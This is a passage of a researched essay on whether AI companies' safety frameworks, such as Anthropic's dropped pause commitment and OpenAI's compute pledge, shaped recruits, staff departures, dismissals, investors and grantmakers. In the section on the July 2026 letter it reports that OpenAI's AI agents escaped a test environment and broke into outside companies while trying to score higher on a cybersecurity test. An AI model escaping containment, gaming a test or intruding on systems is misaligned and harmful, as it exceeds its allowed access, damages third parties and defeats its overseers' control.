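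But a yearly total could hide a dip in the spring, and Zeki's ratio of 22 for Anthropic is from 2025. SignalFire (2026), published four months after the revision, gave no retention figures for individual AI companies. It found that their sales, marketing and design departments had come to resemble those of big technology firms. Anthropic's vacancies in August 2026 included about 90 in sales and just over 60 in AI research and engineering. A salesperson is less likely than a safety researcher to have joined because of a pause commitment, so company-wide figures would understate any reaction among safety researchers.

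Departure figures would also be unlikely to reveal a small effect. Suppose a company of 2,500 people loses 8% of them a year, or about 50 a quarter. Chance alone would often move that number by about seven in either direction, so the total wouldn't show whether ten people had resigned over a broken promise. The prospect of a stock market listing makes the figures even harder to interpret, because it gave disappointed employees a reason to delay leaving.

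Anthropic could look for an effect in its own records by comparing the share of candidates who accepted its offers before and after 24 February. SignalFire put Anthropic's acceptance rate at 95% in January 2026. To have a good chance of detecting a fall to 90%, the company would need roughly 430 offers in each period. That seems feasible for a company hiring this fast, though the comparison would miss anyone who read the news and never applied.

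### Experiments on what employers say about themselves

Researchers studying other industries have avoided some of these problems by telling randomly chosen workers about an employer's good works and not telling others. Because the groups are chosen at random, pay and colleagues should not differ systematically between them.

*Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (Burbano, 2016) reports two such experiments. In one, 434 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for very small jobs, stated the lowest payment they would accept for a one-minute task, up to 30 cents. Some had first read about the employer's charitable giving. A randomly chosen price then determined who got the work, so nobody could gain by overstating their minimum. Workers who had read about the giving asked for an average of 14.0 cents, compared with 15.8 cents for the others. The difference, about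 12%, was significant only at the lenient 10% level.

The effect was much larger among workers with perfect ratings from past employers. Without the message, they asked for about 7 cents more than other workers, and with it they gave up about 6 cents of that premium. Employers most want these workers, but a result for a subgroup is less reliable than the average for all workers.

Burbano's other experiment used a real start-up hiring for data entry on Elance, where freelancers bid for jobs. The 79 applicants bid $130.59 on average if they had read nothing about the company's values, and $73.10 if they had read that it wanted to benefit the community and the environment. This gap of $57.49 (44%) shrank to between $28 and $33 when Burbano excluded extreme bids and adjusted for differences between applicants. The message about values also asked applicants to "support us in our efforts", which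 some may have taken as a hint to bid low.

Nothing bound the start-up to its message, yet applicants apparently accepted less money because of it. Burbano's survey of the Mechanical Turk workers suggests one reason. Those who took the charity programme as a sign that the employer would treat them well tended to ask for less. If recruits read safety frameworks in the same way, a framework might attract people who care little about catastrophic risk but want an employer that seems decent.

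Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, tested whether such a message brings in more applicants. They set up a real data-entry firm and posted the same advertisement on Craigslist in 12 American cities. They sent each of the 1,103 people who replied one of four letters, chosen at random. The letters offered either $11 or $15 an hour, and either included or left out four sentences about charging charitable clients only what the work cost. The table gives the share who went on to apply.

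| | No message | Message about charitable clients |
|---|---|---|
| $11 an hour | 30.1% | 38.2% |
| $15 an hour | 40.8% | 49.4% |

The message raised the application rate by 8.4 percentage points, or about 24%, and the extra $4 an hour raised it by 11 points, or about 32%. With groups of this size, the standard 95% margin of error on the message's effect is nearly 6 points either way, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 14 points. The paper gives a far narrower range, which is hard to reconcile with the uncertainty it reports for each group.

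Hedblom and colleagues then hired 170 of the applicants and estimated that those recruited with the message took about 15% less time per task and were slightly more accurate. *Getting Gig Workers to Do More by Doing Good* (Burbano, 2019) similarly found that a message about charitable giving made online workers more willing to do extra work, especially those who already cared about helping others.

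*When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (List and Momeni, 2017) reports a field experiment in which such messages led some employees to misbehave at work. One possible explanation is moral licensing, in which people who feel they have done good allow themselves to do something bad. A safety researcher might similarly feel that working for a careful company excuses her from objecting to what it does. This is speculation, since the misconduct in the experiment was ordinary cheating and had nothing to do with speaking up.

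### What happens when an employer breaks its word

None of those experiments tested what happens when an employer goes back on what it said. Organisational psychologists study this as psychological contract breach. An employee's psychological contract is whatever she believes her employer owes her, written down or not, and a breach occurs when she believes the employer has failed to deliver it. An Anthropic employee could therefore experience a breach even if the RSP allowed every change the board made.

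*The Impact of Psychological Contract Breach on Work-Related Outcomes* (Zhao, Wayne and colleagues, 2007) combined the results of 51 studies. Employees who believed their employer had broken its promises trusted it less, were less satisfied and committed, and more often intended to leave. But the analysis found no reliable link between this belief and actually leaving, so steady staff numbers at Anthropic after February 2026 would be poor evidence that its employees did not mind. Much of the evidence on breach comes from questionnaires, and unhappy employees may be quicker to see a broken promise.

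DeepMind may be a closer parallel than most of the workplaces in those studies. One former engineer told Nolan that anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". The company also made it harder to publish research. Its hires per departure fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. The founder of Zeki noted that the decline coincided with the stricter publication rules. But rivals were offering large sums at the same time, so the timing does not prove that specialists left because the terms had changed.

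*Corporate Hypocrisy* (Wagner, Lutz and Weitz, 2009) reports experiments on how consumers react when a company's conduct contradicts its stated values. People thought the company more hypocritical if it had announced its values before the contradictory conduct rather than after. Preparing people for bad news softened the reaction. Anthropic made its promise first, the order that made companies seem more hypocritical, but it had also warned readers that the policy would change. The comparison is loose because Anthropic rewrote its promise rather than ignoring it, and the participants were judging a company they did not work for.

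### How far this applies to AI specialists

A 12% reduction in pay was about two cents for Burbano's Mechanical Turk workers, but it would be $48,000 a year for an engineer earning $400,000. No experiment on one-minute tasks can show that the engineer would accept that. The data entry applicants also knew almost nothing about the employer, so four sentences could change their opinion of it. Someone considering Anthropic has probably followed the company for years and knows people who work there, so they may learn little from one more statement about its values.

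An applicant to an AI company could react far more strongly than a data-entry worker, in either direction, because of her views on catastrophic risk. One applicant might turn down a higher salary elsewhere because of a pause commitment, while another might take the commitment as a sign that the company will fall behind. If equal numbers felt each way, the commitment would greatly change who applied without changing the number of applications. Hedblom and colleagues found that their message changed both the number and the mix of applicants.

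The experiments also don't show whether people relied on a particular commitment. They compared a message about good works with no message, so they cannot separate the effect of such a commitment from that of a general impression that the company cares about safety. That impression survived the February revision much better than the commitment did.

### A study that would answer the question

A better experiment would separate the commitment from the impression. A recruiter could follow Hedblom and colleagues, showing everyone the same short advertisement for a job at an AI company and then sending those who replied one of four letters at random:

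- The letter describes the work and pay only.
- It adds that the company takes catastrophic risks seriously.
- It also says the company will pause if its protections are not ready, under a policy that its board can amend.
- It makes the same promise, but the company cannot withdraw it without the consent of an independent body.

Comparing the second and third letters would show what the promise adds to a reputation for caution, and comparing the third and fourth would show whether applicants care that the company can change it. If the recruiter also varied the salary, as Hedblom and colleagues did, the results would show how large a difference in pay each effect is equivalent to.

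To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as theirs, the recruiter would need about 530 people per letter, or roughly 2,100 in all. That is a tenth of the researchers and engineers Zeki tracks. Detecting an effect half as large would require four times as many people.

Keeping such an experiment honest is harder than finding enough applicants. Hedblom and colleagues could honestly mention their charitable clients in some letters and omit them from others because the clients were real. But a company can't truthfully tell one applicant that its promise is binding and another that it is not. Applicants could also look up a well-known company's policy, whichever letter they got.

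In a more practical version, researchers would show specialists pairs of imaginary job offers that differ in pay, shares, colleagues and type of safety commitment, and ask which they would take. People often say they would give up more pay for their principles than they actually would. The researchers could reduce this problem by using the answers to introduce participants to real employers, so that careless or self-flattering answers would lead to less suitable introductions. They could then tell each participant that the company they chose had dropped its commitment, and ask whether they would still take the job and how much more it would have to pay them.

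## Resignations, staff letters and dismissals

Some AI employees have already had to decide whether to stay at a company that failed to keep a commitment. Resigning is a far greater sacrifice than answering a survey, so it is good evidence that someone cared. Their reasons for leaving help show whether they cared about the commitment itself, and most people who left AI companies over safety gave broader reasons.

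### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. Jan Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI pledged to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to this problem over the next four years. The pledge was separate from the Preparedness Framework, released five months later. But it was specific, and recruits had good reason to care about it, because safety researchers can do little with large models without the chips to run them.

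OpenAI did not say how it would calculate the 20%, which it could have supplied immediately or spread over the four years. The pledge covered only the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, so it would become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI grew. If OpenAI's computing power quadrupled, the full 20% would be 5% of the new total.

Leike and Sutskever resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". He also wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never come close to receiving 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

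Leike's resignation from OpenAI is the best-documented link between an unmet commitment and a senior departure from a frontier company. But Leike said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for quite some time, and did not say he was leaving because the company had broken its pledge. The shortage of chips may have been one result of that disagreement.

In July 2024 five senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. Their letter, which Senator Schatz's office published, also asked about retaliation against staff and testing by independent experts. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied publicly on 1 August that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". He presented this as the commitment OpenAI had made a year earlier. The original pledge was for research on controlling superintelligence,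 but the new one could include almost any safety work, such as filters for a commercial product. Schelling expected a retreating negotiator to look for this kind of reinterpretation.

### Why others left OpenAI in 2024

The Decoder, summarising a Vox investigation, counted at least seven safety staff who had left OpenAI since November 2023. OpenAI had dismissed two of them over alleged leaks. Vox's sources attributed the departures to a loss of trust in Altman. Fortune reported that about half of the company's safety-focused staff had left by August.

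Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the seven, told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI was fairly close to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) and was not ready for the consequences. He described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks, and said the communications and lobbying teams had gained influence over what they could publish. His doubts grew after November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman, he returned within days, and three directors focused on safety lost their seats.

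These complaints were about who ran the company and how. Kokotajlo did not name a promise OpenAI had broken, and said he could only guess at his former colleagues' reasons. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left that October, cited limits on publishing as one reason, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, moved to Anthropic, whose Responsible Scaling Policy still included a commitment to pause. The moves alone don't show that the policy attracted them. Leike said he was joining to continue "the superalignment mission" and listed the research he planned to do. Anthropic could offer him that work, and perhaps the chips for it, whether or not it would ever pause.

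### Confidentiality terms and the right to warn

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to agree never to criticise the company or disclose the agreement. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, and said he had expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's net worth. After the report, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares, and it released former employees from most of these agreements.

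Until then, an outsider could not tell whether a former employee was silent because she was content or because she had signed terms that could cost her money if she spoke out. The terms also skewed the public record toward people who felt strongly enough to take that risk.

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The signers asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbade criticism over risks, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked them not to retaliate against staff who went public after other channels had failed.

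The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because these mainly protect people who report illegal acts and many of the risks from AI were not yet regulated. Those laws might not have protected an employee who revealed in 2024 that a company had ignored its own voluntary framework, because ignoring it was not necessarily illegal. All four signers still working at OpenAI withheld their names, which suggests that staff felt exposed.

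OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and that rigorous debate was crucial. It pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a new Safety and Security Committee (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). Altman, the chief executive, was to lead the committee's work (Morris, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, 2024), so it was an awkward place to take a complaint about his priorities.

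Former staff did once object directly to an abandoned commitment. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reported that in 2025 some of them joined outside experts in asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company. OpenAI announced soon afterwards that its non-profit would keep control. State officials had the power to defend the original commitment, which was part of the company's founding structure, but not the Superalignment pledge.

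### Anthropic around version 3.0

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, published his resignation letter on 9 February 2026, fifteen days before the company dropped its pause commitment. Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* quotes him as writing that he had seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He also wrote that staff constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most.

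The passages by Sharma that Gizmodo and Briefly quote don't mention the RSP and give little hint that a revision was near. The dangers he listed went well beyond AI. Gizmodo noted that he wrote of "a whole series of interconnected crises" and cited a book of spiritual philosophy to explain them. Sharma may well have known that the revision was coming, since Drake Thomas recalls that staff could follow the discussions about something like version 3.0 from early 2025.

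No Anthropic employee appears to have resigned publicly over version 3.0 itself, and there seems to have been no staff letter against it. That same year, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. The contrast is some evidence that the revision caused less anger inside the industry than the military dispute did. It is weak evidence about Anthropic, whose staff did not need to petition the company on military use because it had already refused the Pentagon.

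### The July 2026 letter

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents had been trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said soon afterwards that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

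A week after the disclosure, employees of frontier companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day from staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Willison (2026) counted 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories included Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Sutskever, who by then had his own company.

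The signers asked the US government to support international work on technical and political ways to slow automated AI research across the industry, in case that becomes necessary. As thezvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they did not ask any company to slow down immediately. They also did not accuse any company of breaking its word. They wrote that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and Anthropic gave the same explanation for dropping its pause commitment.

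An employee could therefore sign either because she regretted losing that commitment or because she agreed that it had been unworkable. She took little risk in signing, since chief executives and senior scientists had also signed. The number of signatures shows that the idea of a coordinated slowdown had wide support among AI researchers, but not how many of them would have wanted their own company to stop first.

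### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X, accusing both of racing towards AI that could improve itself and "gambling with our lives". Newton, who disclosed being engaged to an Anthropic employee, reported in the column *The AI safety vibe shift* (2026) that Coxon's posts drew 159 million views.

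The thread, which the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi reproduced, does not mention the RSP or any other safety framework. Coxon gave the AI race as his reason. He said that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but that they believed nobody else would act responsibly and so they had to get there first. In his view, a private company should not take this gamble, and avoiding a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

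Coxon told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had been at Anthropic for only four months, so he joined after version 3.0 had removed the pause commitment. He therefore cannot have joined because of the commitment and resigned when it was dropped. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would end up cutting corners.

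Coxon's resignation still has some bearing on the revision, because he rejected the argument about careless rivals on which version 3.0 depends. Someone who believed in the old commitment might have expected Anthropic to reject that argument too. Coxon therefore left over the reasoning behind the policy, though there is no sign that the policy itself had mattered to him.

In a television interview that month, Amodei said Coxon had not mainly been expressing concern about Anthropic. Coxon disavowed this almost immediately, according to *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026).

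### Two colleagues who agreed and stayed

Evan Hubinger, who had firmly defended the RSP in 2023 and now led Anthropic's alignment science, replied to Coxon publicly. He wrote, "Jacob is correct here," and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it had no plan yet for making superintelligent systems safe and was "not clearly on track" to have one (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

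Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote a longer post in a personal capacity. Marks said that developers continued building AI because of commercial incentives and fear of less responsible rivals, and that many of their staff "desperately want to slow down". Marks described that wish as the intent of the July letter, though the letter's request was cautious and sounded less urgent. Marks stayed at Anthropic in the hope that safety research there would make the worst outcomes less likely.

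Hubinger and Marks held much the same beliefs about the danger as Coxon, so their different decisions may instead reflect the kind of work they did. A safety researcher can think a company is reckless and still believe that her own research makes it less so, while a pretraining researcher's work makes models more capable. For the same reason, a broken commitment might lead the pretraining researcher to resign and the safety researcher to stay, even if it angered them equally.

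### OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026

In early October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, all from its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident independently.

OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Fortune there had been a pattern of misconduct but gave no details. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

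The three published a four-page letter on 8 October, and each gave a separate account. Forlini (2026) collected these accounts in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that it dismissed him for the way he communicated with METR. He responded, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang said she was told she had been dismissed for accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not completed her request to remove it. Balesni, who had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, believed that OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. All three denied leaking concerns about Astra to the press.

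Outsiders cannot settle this without the evidence OpenAI has withheld. A company that holds dangerous technology must be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and it may have good reasons not to publish the details. But Korbak and Wang report such different reasons that a single explanation, whether misconduct or retaliation, may not cover both cases. OpenAI also had reason to expect suspicion. In 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, for alleged leaking, Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a safety document he had shared with outside researchers for comment.

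In the 2026 dispute, none of the three said they had left because of a commitment, but they urged OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models and to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors into the company. They feared OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors less access. Two months earlier, OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which watched for catastrophic risks, and given the work to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026).

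Whichever account is right, the dismissals may make the company's commitments harder to check, because evaluators depend on employees to answer questions fully, and employees now have to wonder which answers could get them fired.

### What leaving and staying achieved

Coxon's resignation quickly had effects outside the companies. Within days, three senators who had disagreed about AI were backing the same safety bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). The speaker of New York's city council asked Coxon to testify at a hearing on 5 October, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Several researchers had previously resigned with similar warnings and attracted far less attention.

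One difference was that colleagues who had stayed confirmed what Coxon said, as Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. A departing employee may be bitter or misinformed, and a company can say so, but that is much harder when the head of its own alignment research agrees with him. Coxon probably also helped Hubinger and Marks reach more people.

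Collective action by staff who stayed has had mixed results. Nolan writes that OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training partly in response to the concerns behind the July letter, though the security incidents were reason enough to pause. On 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. In 2024, publicity about departures led OpenAI to give former staff the right to speak and to restate its pledge on computing power, but the company did not bring back the Superalignment team. None of these actions has restored Anthropic's pause commitment, though as far as the public record shows, nobody had demanded that.

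People who stay may also achieve things that outsiders never see, such as talking a manager out of weakening a test. Because resignations announced on X are public, leaving looks more effective than it is, at least compared with objecting quietly.

### Who can afford to speak

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and its shares vest only after six. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, although he still held shares in OpenAI. Few of his colleagues were in that position. Someone who joined in 2023, when the pause commitment was new, has had years to accumulate shares and would lose more if public criticism lowered their price. The employees most likely to have relied on the commitment therefore have some of the strongest financial reasons to keep quiet about it.

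The number of prominent resignations also reveals little to outsiders about how many employees objected to a revision. If 200 employees were upset, 5% of them resigned over it, and one in ten of those who resigned explained why in public, there would be one public explanation. There would also be one if only 20 employees were upset but half of them resigned, with the same share explaining why.

Anthropic's stock market listing will not immediately make it clearer why employees stay or leave. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by late November Anthropic was a public company worth about $1 trillion, but newly listed companies usually stop employees from selling shares for some months. If many people then leave in 2027, some may have been waiting since February 2026 to leave on principle, but others will leave because they can afford to stop working.

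## How the frameworks affected investors, grantmakers and donors

Anthropic raised its first $124 million in May 2021, according to *Two Anthropics*, an essay on how the company has changed. It published its first Responsible Scaling Policy more than two years later, so those investors cannot have relied on the policy's pause commitment. Some early investors instead expected that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities.

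### What early investors understood about the frontier

Two investors in Anthropic's first round, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, were already known for worrying about AI. Moskovitz also became a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board. He believed that Anthropic had an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier, according to a LessWrong writer who saw his remark before it disappeared from public view. A critic of the company reports that Nishad Singh, an executive at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, got the same impression. FTX bought $500 million of non-voting shares in Anthropic after the first round.

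Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, has given the fullest account, though not as an investor. After talking to Dario Amodei at some length in October 2022, Gwern understood that Anthropic would spend heavily on scaling and build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but that it would release only its second-best models and wait for a competitor to move before catching up.

A company could train the most capable model in the world and still follow the policy Gwern described, as long as it kept the model to itself. A promise never to advance the frontier would rule out even training such a model. Gwern thought the first two Claude models were consistent with the policy. Claude 3 Opus was consistent with neither commitment, because Anthropic released it in March 2024 and presented it as an advance on the frontier.

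The LessWrong writer offered several explanations. Moskovitz and Gwern may have read too much into what Amodei said. Amodei may have explained himself badly, changed his mind later, chosen words that reassured an important investor without committing the company, or lied. The writer thought even careless wording was serious from someone raising huge sums to build a dangerous technology. A single misunderstanding is less likely because several people came away with similar impressions, though people in the same circle could have picked up the idea from one another.

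None of these accounts establishes that an investor relied on the assurance. They do not cover when Moskovitz or Singh formed the belief, or whether either would have invested without it. Gwern's conversation took place after Anthropic's first two funding rounds. In November 2026 Moskovitz told the New York Times that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, "invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing." The statement, reproduced on LessWrong in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026), explains the couple's aim but does not mention a promise.

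### Why Tallinn invested and Wei Dai did not

Tallinn also took part in Anthropic's $580 million second round in April 2022, according to the investor database Pipeseed. A year later, Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* quoted him as saying "Plan A failed" about his approach to investing in AI. He said he had wanted to "displace money that doesn't care", and had put more than $100 million into over 100 start-ups. He complained that people who worried about AI in private were avoiding public steps that would deal with the problem. Anthropic had not yet published the RSP, so the RSP cannot explain his investments or his disappointment.

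Tallinn has since defended the investment itself. He argues that Anthropic's founders could have raised just as much from venture capitalists, perhaps at a better price, but came to investors like him because they did not want the profit motive to shape their early strategy. His general policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He gives away more when he is richer, and AI shares are likely to be worth most if AI advances quickly, which is when he thinks his giving matters most. He has tried to imagine a world in which he had declined to invest, and does not find it obviously better.

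Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. Dai did not want to signal approval of the company's plans, contribute to activities that seemed to increase the risk of catastrophe, or become biased in its favour. Tallinn says the worry about signalling approval made him hesitate too.

If Tallinn is right that venture capitalists would have replaced his money, having him as an investor may have helped Anthropic more than the money itself. He thinks it plausible, though unclear, that pointing to investors who shared its concerns helped the company attract its first recruits. A recruit in 2021 might therefore have trusted Anthropic partly because Tallinn and Moskovitz did, without knowing what either had been told.

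### The seat on OpenAI's board

Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker Moskovitz and Tuna funded, had taken a different approach with OpenAI. In March 2017 it awarded OpenAI, then a non-profit, $30 million over three years. The grant bought no shares, but Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, took charge of overseeing its safety and governance work.

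According to *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), Open Philanthropy made the grant mainly for its partnership with OpenAI. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within about 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups working only on risk. Open Philanthropy wanted to be close enough to learn and to affect decisions. Karnofsky planned to visit roughly once a week and to encourage research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend.

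OpenAI's published statements also mattered to Open Philanthropy, though less than a board seat. Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI as widely as possible, because some breakthroughs might be too dangerous to share. OpenAI then wrote that it expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns. After that, Open Philanthropy said it knew of no clear remaining disagreement. It still expected disagreements later, which is one reason it valued the board seat more.

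The price attracted criticism at once. Commenters on *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, a 2017 blog post, discussed what the money was really for. One said they would be glad if OpenAI had a good safety programme it could not otherwise fund, but that this would make Open Philanthropy's stated reasons seriously misleading.

Open Philanthropy planned to base renewal on whether OpenAI had become a positive force for reducing risk, or whether the partnership was helping it become one. These criteria left room for judgement, and OpenAI could not meet them just by following the letter of a policy. The New York Times reported that Moskovitz later fell out with OpenAI's leaders anyway, as it became more of a business.

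Moskovitz had no vote on Anthropic's board, and FTX's shares carried no votes, so both had to trust the founders more than Open Philanthropy had trusted OpenAI. By the time Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, it had raised far more from other people, so its first investors could no longer threaten to withhold money it badly needed. Its first round was less than 4% of the $3.5 billion it raised in one round in early 2025.

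### Investors who came after the RSP

Anthropic began seeking money from investors outside the safety community before it had a framework. In April 2023 TechCrunch reported on the company's pitch for its third funding round, which included a plan to train a model with about 10²⁵ calculations. Some people in the safety community were alarmed because they had expected Anthropic to hold back and learned of its plans from a journalist. The table shows which commitments existed when investors and grantmakers made the main decisions.

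| Decision | Date | Commitment at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI | March 2017 | No framework, but a board seat |
| Anthropic's first round, $124 million | May 2021 | No framework |
| Anthropic's second round, $580 million | April 2022 | No framework |
| Anthropic's $3.5 billion round | Early 2025 | RSP with a pause commitment and an escape clause about rivals |
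| Round valuing Anthropic at $380 billion | Mid-February 2026 | The same, shortly before version 3.0 |
| Stock market listing at $1.5 trillion | November 2026 | RSP without a general pause commitment |

Only people who invested in 2025 and early 2026 could have relied on a written promise to pause. Some may have liked the RSP because they thought a careful company would win more business customers or have fewer scandals. Others may have assumed that Anthropic would drop the promise if it became too expensive. Both groups could find the company attractive without worrying about catastrophe, since its revenue had grown from nothing to about $10 billion a year within three years.

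Anthropic's valuation roughly quadrupled between the February funding round and the November listing, so investors did not desert the company when it dropped the pause commitment. The rise does not show whether they approved of the change, because any effect of the policy on the price would be tiny compared with that of fast-growing sales.

Later investors also have more influence over Anthropic than the early ones, because the company may want their money again. Discussing investment from the Gulf states, Amodei acknowledged that the implicit promise of more money in future rounds could give investors "some soft power". He thought Anthropic should see how much it could raise without agreeing to their other requests, and keep refusing if they insisted.

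### Habryka's estimate and the evaluators

Grantmakers had a more direct reason than investors to care about if-then commitments, because evaluators sought grants to build the tests. Habryka estimated that such plans absorbed about 60% of the safety community's talent and funding, excluding safety work inside the AI companies.

One critic on LessWrong thought this was too high, because plenty of people had kept working on ways to understand and reduce misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its designers did not intend. The critic's example was Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems. Habryka agreed that such work had continued, but thought few organisations outside the companies did it.

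The same critic said that METR and Apollo had moved away from the if-then strategy at least a year before version 3.0. METR had put much of its effort into measuring the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, based on how long a human would need. Habryka was unsure how this would make the world safer, although he thought it was usually worthwhile to help people understand what was happening. If the critic is right, evaluators were using the money they were given for other work well before Anthropic dropped its pause commitment.

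METR's founder, Beth Barnes, described several ways METR can be useful even if no company promises to pause. It can look for weaknesses that companies have missed in their protections, help make sure that worrying incidents become public and are properly analysed, and help politicians respond sensibly if they become more willing to act. Barnes also wants there to be an expert organisation with few conflicts of interest that can act as a counterweight to the companies.

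Barnes also disputed that METR had absorbed much experienced talent. She said that only two or three of its current employees had worked full-time on technical AI safety before joining, and that she tracked this because she did not want to pull people away from other good work. Another forum user replied by naming 14 staff who had long been part of the community and would probably be working on related projects otherwise. Barnes went through the names and said that some had come to METR from university and others had worked on policy or grantmaking. She conceded that her first wording was an overstatement.

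Barnes was counting people who had left a technical safety job, whereas the other user was counting people who might have taken one. Someone hired straight from university has left no safety job, but could have spent the same years on another safety project. Habryka's estimate concerns the work people could have done instead, which a list of previous employers only partly reveals.

Public grant records do not settle the matter either. Open Philanthropy's database lists each grant's recipient, size and date, but puts nearly all its work on AI risk into one broad category. For example, that category includes $2.5 million for RAND to spend at its chief executive's discretion, about $710,000 for MATS, a training scheme for safety researchers, and about $2.6 million for computing power at a Berkeley laboratory. RAND defined the security levels that some frameworks use, so a generous count might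 treat its grant, 43% of the three grants' total, as funding for if-then commitments and therefore as support for Habryka's view. A stricter count would include none of the money, because RAND does many other things.

Three grants are far too few to support an estimate for the whole field. The grantmakers' written reasons for every AI safety grant made from 2023 to 2025 could provide better evidence. Two people could read them separately and mark the grants whose justification depended on a company stopping when a test showed danger. If the two mostly agreed, the resulting count would be much more informative than anyone's memory.

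Evaluators also have new work under Version 3.0, because Anthropic now wants outsiders to review some of its Risk Reports. A grantmaker who funded METR because of the old pause commitment could keep funding it to support this work instead.

### Where Anthropic's new wealth may go

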